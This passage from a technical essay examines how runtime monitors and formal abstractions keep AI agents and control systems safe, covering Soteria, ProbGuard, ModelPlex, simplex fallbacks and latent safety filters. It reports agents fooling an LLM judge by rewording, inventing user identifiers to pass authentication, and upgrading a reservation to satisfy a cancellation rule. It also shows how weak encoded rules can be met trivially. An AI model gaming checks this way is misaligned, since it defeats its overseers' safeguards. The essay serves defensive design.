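The absence of violations is less informative than it looks, because the monitor enforced the same rules the researchers used to count violations. Without the monitor, agents with verified plans still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 42% with Gemini 3 Flash. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence that the plans help, though its size varies. In five repeated airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for a simpler rule-based monitor, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

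Some of the facts mean little under the printed rules. In the retail tasks, a user counts as authenticated once the agent has called a tool that looks up a user by email address or by name and postcode. The rule doesn't require the lookup to succeed or the customer to be that user. A part of a computer cluster counts as production if its name contains "prod", so the rule protects a test area called "product-demo" but not a live one called "main". Another rule lets the agent delete database entries only if the command includes a condition, but "where 1 = 1", which is true of every entry, satisfies the rule.

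Facts in the log also never expire. A rule lets the agent cancel a retail order if any earlier lookup showed it as pending. If the shop ships the order a minute after that lookup, the lookup still satisfies the rule, even if a newer one shows that the order has shipped. Only the cancellation tool could then prevent the mistake.

### ProbGuard: probabilities learned from runs

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns the steps between abstract states from recorded runs. Experts choose yes-or-no facts, which a short program computes from the system's current state. For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended, the facts are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away too long". The experts also list which steps are possible.

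The learned model is a Markov chain, which gives each step a single probability. Suppose the recordings contain n steps out of some abstract state, m of which lead to state b, and the experts allow k different next states. The estimated probability of a step to b is then:

(m + 1) / (n + k)

Adding 1 to the count of each possible step keeps that step in the model even if it was never recorded. With 30 recorded steps and four possible next states, a state that never came next gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%. A step that the experts have ruled out gets a probability of zero, even if it occurs in the recordings.

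At each decision, the monitor computes the probability of staying safe from the current abstract state onwards. If this falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor, with a threshold of 0.9 | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
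| Warns the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

The method was also tested on driving software that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. With a threshold of 0.7, most warnings came much earlier, but the false-alarm rate was 100%.

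Wang and colleagues prove that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the proof requires between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios and between 530 and about 100,000 in the household ones. They used 30 per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they tested. They dropped the added 1 to keep the driving figure that low, so every step that didn't occur in the recordings gets a probability of zero.

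Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more runs wouldn't fix a badly chosen set of facts. If the facts don't include whether an unattended pan contains oil, the learned probability averages over pans with and without it, the same problem as with the robot on wet and dry floors. The recordings also come from runs without the monitor, and an agent that has just received a warning may behave differently.

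The evidence for the four soundness conditions is therefore as follows.

| Condition | Soteria | ProbGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Holds by construction, since every run has a log | Measured: the model contains the combinations of facts that occurred in the recordings |
| Start | Holds for the log, which starts empty; assumed for the user's identity and the details of the request | Assumed: the monitor trusts the program that computes the current facts |
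| Steps | Proved for the plan, but only relative to the contracts, which are assumed apart from a check of each result; no steps for other actors | Measured on 30 runs per scenario; the list of impossible steps is assumed |
| Danger | Assumed, after people have compared the rules with the policy | Assumed: experts define the unsafe states |

### A backup that may not exist

A small example brings these weaknesses together. An agent tidies up a company's databases. It may delete production data, meaning the live data that customers rely on, only if a backup exists. The builder uses three facts with two values each:

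- The system is "production" or "test", according to its name.
- The backup is "yes" or "no". It becomes "yes" when the backup command reports success.
- A violation has or hasn't occurred, meaning that the agent has deleted production data without a backup.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 abstract states, and the four with a violation are dangerous. A gate in front of the database allows a deletion only if the system is "test" or the backup is "yes". The four states without a violation form an invariant, because backing up changes only the backup value and the gate blocks every deletion that would cause a violation. The proof about the table is correct, but its conclusion can fail in the real system in at least three ways.

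Suppose a disk fault corrupts the backup file, but the command still reports success. The gate then allows the deletion, and the data are lost. The label in the model still counts as safe, so the danger condition fails.

**Another process deletes the backup.** Suppose the backup file is intact when the gate checks the fact, but a clean-up job deletes the file before the agent's deletion runs. The table contains only the agent's own actions, so it has no step from "yes" to "no", and the step condition fails.

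**The system has the wrong label.** If a production system has the name of a test system, the gate never requires a backup. The model starts in "test" while the real system is production, so the start condition fails. Labelling a test system "production" usually just blocks harmless deletions, but it can lead to data loss. An agent trying to back up production may copy the mislabelled test system instead, which sets the backup to "yes", and then delete the real production data at another address.

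The label "isolated" can be wrong in the same way, for example if the instructions for a security test tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet.

### Repairing the backup model

The first repair is to allow "unknown" as a value for both the system and the backup, and to start with both unknown. The gate treats an unknown system as production and an unknown backup as missing.

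Measurements then replace names and reports as the basis for each value. The backup value becomes "yes" only after a trial restore, in which a program loads the file onto a spare machine and compares it with the original data. The system value becomes "test" only if the database, queried over the same connection that will carry the deletion, returns an identifier that is on a list of test systems.

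The table also needs steps for other actors. Another process may damage or delete the backup at any time, so the builder adds a step from "yes" to "unknown". The proof now fails, as it should, because this step can always happen between the check and the deletion. More checking can't prevent that, so the builder has to change the system. Some storage services can lock a file so that nobody can alter or delete it before a set time. The builder adds a fact for whether the lock will last at least another hour, and gives each deletion a time limit of ten minutes. The step from "yes" to "unknown" can't occur while the lock lasts, so the builder can remove it in that case.

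The gate accepts a trial restore only if it began after the agent locked the backup. If the agent ran the trial restore first, another process could damage the backup before the agent locked it.

With three values each for the system and the backup, and two each for the lock and the violation, the model has 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 abstract states instead of 8. The proof needs only 16, because the gate treats "no" and "unknown" backups alike, and "production" and "unknown" systems alike. Separating "no" from "unknown" backups still helps the agent, which can test an existing backup if the value is "unknown" but has to make a new one if it is "no".

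The larger cost is in blocked actions. Suppose the agent requests 1,000 deletions a month, 200 on systems named as production and 800 on systems named as test. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic:

| Reason for blocking | Old gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| The backup command failed | 10 | 10 |
| The trial restore found a corrupt file | 0 | 4 |
| The database was too large for a trial restore | 0 | 16 |
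| The system returned no identifier | 0 | 50 |
| Total | 10 | 80 |

If one of the 50 unidentified systems is actually a production system with no backup, the new gate prevents five losses a month and blocks 65 harmless deletions. Adding the missing identifiers would stop most of these unnecessary blocks, so the builder should do that first. He et al. measured a similar drawback in computer work, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than with no safeguard.

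The repaired proof still depends on the lock, which an administrator may be able to remove, and on the comparison after the trial restore. The rule also doesn't limit the age of the backup, so the deletion destroys any orders customers placed after the backup. The builder has to stop new entries before making the backup or get the company to accept a maximum loss, such as one hour of orders.

### Facts that a language model decides

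Setting the value of a fact like "the customer has agreed" or "the manager approved this" requires reading text, and in practice a language model often does the reading. No test can check such a fact the way a trial restore checks a backup.

Formal rules tend to leave such facts out or check a substitute. In Soteria's retail rules, the agent may cancel an order only if the reason is "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake". The monitor checks which phrase the agent passes to the tool, not what the customer wrote. In one of the printed airline plans, an insured customer may cancel for health or weather reasons, but the corresponding rule checks only for insurance.

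He and colleagues also compared Soteria with a safeguard that has a language model check each proposed call against the policy and blocks the calls the model judges to be violations. With this safeguard, agents still broke at least one rule in 18% to 40% of airline tasks, 9% to 13% of retail tasks and 14% to 37% of computer tasks, depending on the agent's model. The safeguard cut GPT-5.4-mini's rate on computer tasks from 58% to 14%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate on airline tasks was 18% with and without it.

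These figures don't isolate misreadings, because some rules require a later action, which a judge of single calls can't enforce, and because each model judged its own calls. But the figures are still far too high for a certificate.

A judge's low error rate on ordinary text would be a poor guide to its reliability against an agent that keeps trying. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe requests, independently for each wording. An agent that rewords a blocked unsafe request up to 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting it accepted, because it can continue until it reaches a wording that the judge gets wrong. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since agents normally try again after an error to finish their task.

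Dantas and colleagues describe a similar result in a study of two small open-weight models on customer-service tasks. A safeguard intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the safeguard blocked them, the agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication. Nobody has replicated these figures, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the figures as very low. They recommend checking each identifier against a list of real ones, a measurement comparable to the trial restore, but found no system that does this.

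An agent can also make a fact true in a way that defeats the purpose of checking it. He and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4-mini had to cancel two airline reservations. The airline's policy lets customers cancel business-class reservations, so the agent upgraded one of the two to business class and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit. Soteria would have stopped the agent until it had checked for flown flights, but the printed eligibility rule accepts any earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent can satisfy this rule by upgrading the reservation and looking it up again before cancelling it. Builders should therefore ask whether the agent itself can change each fact that grants a permission.

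A language model's reading is still useful if it can only make the gate stricter. For example, a model that reads emails might be able to change "approved" to "unknown" but never the reverse. Every action that passes the stricter gate would also have passed the original one, so the proof still holds, and the most a misreading can do is block an action unnecessarily. The approval itself has to come from something simpler, such as a button the manager presses.

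### How much the openness of language matters

Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for guaranteed-safe AI. Critics object that supporters restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when defending its feasibility, yet present it as necessary for current and near-future AI in general when arguing for its importance. The critics also ask how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, and what share of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were confined to tasks that people can formally verify.

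The concession matters less than it first seems for agents that use software, because much of the damage they could do is through tool calls. The gate in front of the database needs no model of language, because it assumes that the language model may request anything, for any reason, and checks only facts about backups and systems. The critics' objection is much stronger where the text itself does the harm, as with bad medical advice or a fraudulent message.

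Restricting an agent to a list of approved messages would close the domain again, but it would also sacrifice most of a language model's usefulness. Without such a list, the formal rules barely constrain content. Soteria's rules for sending an email require a subject, some text and an "@" in the address. An email asking an administrator to remove the lock from a backup can meet all three requirements. If the administrator complies, the step from "yes" to "unknown" becomes possible again, and the proof about the database no longer holds. A builder who lets the same agent write emails and delete data therefore has to include the administrator among the other actors or use a lock that no administrator can remove.

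## Detecting in operation that the abstraction no longer holds

Many changes can invalidate a proof while the agent is running, such as a removed lock, a worn pump or a wet floor. At every step, a monitor can compare the model with what happens and hand control to a simpler fallback controller when the two disagree. This prevents harm only if the disagreement shows up early enough.

### Deriving the check from the proof

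The obvious thing to monitor is the safety requirement itself, but an alarm that goes off when the tank's level exceeds 8 metres comes too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, point out that an alarm on leaving the invariant is also too late, because the proof about the controller no longer applies there. Their method, first published in 2014, checks whether the model can explain each step that the system has just taken. It works as follows:

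1. The builder proves that the model is safe.
2. A program writes down the claim that at least one run of the model leads from an earlier measured state to a later one.
3. A theorem prover simplifies this claim until only arithmetic on the measured values remains. The parts it can't settle in advance become the monitor.
4. During operation, the monitor inserts each pair of consecutive measurements into the arithmetic.
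5. If the result is false, the fallback controller takes over.

For the tank, let x be the level before a step and y the level after it. With a 3-metre pump and a leak of up to 1 metre, the monitor checks that:

x + 2 ≤ y ≤ x + 3, if x is below 4
x − 1 ≤ y ≤ x, if x is 4 or more

This check is the model monitor. The method can also produce a controller monitor, which checks each action before it reaches the pump, and a prediction monitor. The prediction monitor calculates whether an action could make the system violate the invariant before the next check, allowing for the real system to deviate from the model by up to a stated amount.

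Mitsch and Platzer simulated a water tank with a check every 2 seconds. The controller monitor detected an unsafe command after 4 seconds. Between seconds 12 and 14, a small unexpected inflow raised the water. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the commands were correct, but the model monitor detected it at the next check, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. The checks take little computation to produce and run. For a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, the faster version of the tool generated each controller monitor in under half a minute, and the largest monitor contained 163 arithmetic and logical operators.

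### What the theorem guarantees and assumes

The main theorem states that the current state is safe if the run started in a state the proof covers and every pair of measurements so far has passed the check. If the model allows every step, the whole measured history is a run of the model, and the proof covers all such runs. The reason for a deviation doesn't matter. For example, if the pump delivers 3.5 metres while 0.7 metres leak out, the level rises by 2.8 metres, the check passes, and the proof still applies.

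The theorem covers the measured moments up to now, but not the time between measurements or the next step. To cover those, the builder needs the prediction monitor, a limit on the time between checks, and a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that no method can guarantee safety without a limit on the deviation. In that case, the monitor can only start the fallback as early as possible.

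The monitor also needs a value for every quantity that the model changes, and a known limit on each sensor's error. A step now passes if any true levels within that error could explain the readings, so the check is more permissive and can miss a slow change. Suppose the sensor can be off by up to 10 centimetres either way, and rain through the open hatch raises the water by 10 centimetres per step while the pump is off. The model allows no rise, but sensor error could explain any single rise of up to 20 centimetres, so every pair of consecutive readings passes while the level climbs from 7 metres to more than 8. A monitor that tracks all the true levels consistent with the whole history would raise an alarm after three steps, when the readings have risen by 30 centimetres.

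The most delicate assumption is that the fallback is safe. The builder has proved this in the model, but the fallback takes over when the model is found to be wrong. The builder therefore needs a separate argument that the fallback works despite the deviation. In the tank example, switching the pump off works however much the pump delivers, as long as the pump still responds to the switch.

Errors in the monitor's own code are a separate risk. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this risk by generating verified executable programs from verified models. The remaining uncertainty is whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the generated monitors check during operation. The researchers tested the result on ordinary robot hardware.

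### A pump that delivers 5 metres

Suppose a technician replaces the tank's pump, and the new one delivers 5 metres per step instead of 3. If the pump starts when the water level is 1 metre, the next level is between 5 and 6 metres, but the model allows only 3 to 4. The monitor raises an alarm, the fallback switches the pump off, and the tank is still safe. If the pump starts when the level is 3.9 metres, the level can reach 8.9 metres. The model allows at most 6.9, so the monitor raises an alarm here too, but the tank has already overflowed.

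In regular operation, the late alarm is more likely. The water falls by at most 1 metre per step, so the pump always starts between 3 and 4 metres. If every leak between 0 and 1 metre is equally likely, the new pump's first run overflows the tank in about two cases out of three.

A monitor that checks only the labels would detect the problem even later. It would accept a rise from 1 to 6 metres because the table contains the step from low to middle. The first step it would flag is the one from low to high, which is the overflow itself. Monitoring the most detailed model for which measurements exist is therefore better, even if three labels are enough for the proof.

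The builder can calculate the margin that would make the alarm early enough. Let T be the level below which the controller starts the pump, P the most that the pump can deliver per step, and h the time, in steps, from the start of the pump until the fallback has stopped it. The level stays below T + P·h during that time, so the tank is safe if:

T + P·h ≤ 8

With one check per step, h is 1. If P is 5, T can be at most 3, so the builder has to lower the threshold by 1 metre. The original design kept the level below 7, which left 1 metre unused, but the new pump can add 2 metres more than the old one.

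Checking more often also helps. At the original threshold of 4 metres, h can be at most 0.8. With ten checks per step and a fallback that needs another tenth of a step to stop the pump, h is 0.2 and the level stays below 5 metres. (This assumes that the water leaks out evenly, since a sudden leak could hide the extra inflow.)

A prediction monitor gives the same limit as the lower threshold. Before starting the pump, it checks whether x + 5 is at most 8, so it blocks the pump at 3.9 metres. Both methods require knowing the limit P in advance. If the new pump delivers 6 metres, a tank with a threshold of 3 metres can still overflow before the first alarm.

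### Staying within reach of the fallback

The simplex arrangement combines a capable main controller, which may be unverified, with a simple and reliable fallback. The main controller only has to stay in states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. In *black-box simplex*, a program checks this before each action. The check only has to cover the next step or two, because the proof about the fallback covers everything after that.

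The car driving towards a wall at 30 metres per second needs 60 metres to stop. If the main controller decides every half second, the car covers up to 15 metres between decisions. The main controller can therefore keep control while the wall is at least 75 metres away. Once the wall is closer than that, the fallback brakes, so the car stops in time even if the main controller is a neural network that has never learned to brake.

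The calculation depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that reduces braking from 7.5 to 5 m/s², the car needs 90 metres to stop, so a handover at 75 metres is too late. As with the pump, the builder has to allow for the worst deviation in advance, here by setting the handover at 105 metres.

Some systems have no simple safe action. Stopping is usually safe for a software agent that hasn't started a deletion, but the robot arm with the pan of wax caused overheating by leaving the pan where it was. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing the whole arrangement with delayed alarms, faulty sensors, a disabled monitor and an unavailable fallback. The survey counts detection without a timely response as "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence".

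### Monitors for learned world models

A learned world model has no equations from which to derive a check. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead uses the disagreement among five to ten small networks trained to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations. When the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the safety filter treats the predicted state as a failure and steers the robot away from it. If even the fallback action leads to high disagreement, an extended version of the rule stops the robot so that a person can help.

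The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out runs to limit how often a new run from the same conditions will exceed it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the held-out runs contain only familiar situations. For a robot that played Jenga, the threshold allowed up to 10% of steps to count as unfamiliar in at least 90% of normal runs. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting false alarms per hour of operation. At the robot's 15 images per second, a 10% rate would be 5,400 false alarms an hour.

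Seo and colleagues measured both kinds of error with a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. A state counted as unsafe if the car could no longer avoid failure.

| Monitor | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 56.1% | 1.3% |
| Disagreement, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 3.3% | 14.8% |
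| Unfamiliarity of the latent state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% |

The last monitor did badly because a world model often predicts a familiar state after an unfamiliar action. In one example, the model predicted that a car entering a danger zone would jump back to a safe place. A monitor therefore has to check the action as well as the predicted state.

The filter also reduced failures in harder tasks. When a simulated arm pulled a block from a stack, the failure rate was 41% without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement, and 20% with the new one. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. On the real Jenga robot, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the older filter and 8% with the new one.

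Disagreement among the networks can't reveal an error they all share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training, much like the tank with the stronger pump. The networks' disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. But the difference between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone.

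Cao and Bansal therefore built a filter that uses this difference. It draws a ball around each prediction, enlarges the ball when recent errors have been large, and assumes the true state is the most dangerous point inside. The filter steered the car away in time. They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received images that were ten steps old, the filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing method.

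The method resembles the model monitor for the tank, but its guarantee is much weaker. Under the theorem, with the settings used on the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the ball's radius in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/n of n steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, this limit is 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

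The comparison is also less independent than a reading of the tank's level, because the encoder infers the latent state from both the prediction and the new image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a latent filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps, so no monitor of this kind would detect the overheating battery, which did not affect the latent state.

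### Which soundness conditions a monitor can test

A monitor can test three of the four conditions, but only for quantities it measures. Except for the start condition, it can detect a violation only after it has occurred.

| Condition | What a monitor can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A measured state without a label, once the system is in it | Unlabelled states that the system hasn't reached yet |
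| Start | A measured starting state outside the model's starting labels, before the agent acts | Differences that no sensor shows, such as an unregistered load on a robot |
| Steps | A measured step that the model doesn't contain, once it has happened | Missing steps that haven't happened yet |
| Danger | Nothing, unless a separate sensor recognises the harm itself | A dangerous state behind a label that counts as safe |

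The start condition is the easiest to enforce, because the agent can refuse to begin if it is not met. For the danger condition, a perfect record of passed checks is no evidence that it holds. The tank at 8.3 metres whose gauge shows "8" passes every check. So does the database agent with a corrupt backup, because a successful backup is a step in the model. Only a different measurement, such as a trial restore, can reveal the mistake.

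### Whether monitoring undercuts the guarantee

Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but argues that planning for it would be pointless if one believed the guarantee was real. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI reply that the guarantee is conditional. For example, a proof may show that a tank is safe if its pump raises the level by at most 3 metres, and the monitor checks whether the pump stays within that limit. A proof alone can't check this, because the pump can change after the proof is finished.

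The reply is correct, and the ModelPlex theorem makes it precise. But the monitor only replaces one assumption about the world, that the pump delivers at most 3 metres, with a weaker one, that it never delivers more than 5 and always stops when told to. The weaker assumption is easier to justify, perhaps from the size of the inlet pipe, but it still needs evidence from outside the proof. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore applies to anyone who presents the result as unconditional. Even some supporters describe the approach as one layer of defence among several, and one finds the word "guaranteed" misleading for that reason.

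ARIA's programme includes monitoring in both roles. In the thesis of May 2026, Ammann lists it as an extra layer of defence that checks whether observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and alerts people to anomalies that may affect safety. For automated control of physical systems, Ammann also describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified. This role is more demanding because the certificate has to cover the time between a deviation and the backup's response. The thesis sets no general limits for reaction times or false alarms, so builders will have to derive them for each application, as the tank's builder does with T + P·h ≤ 8.
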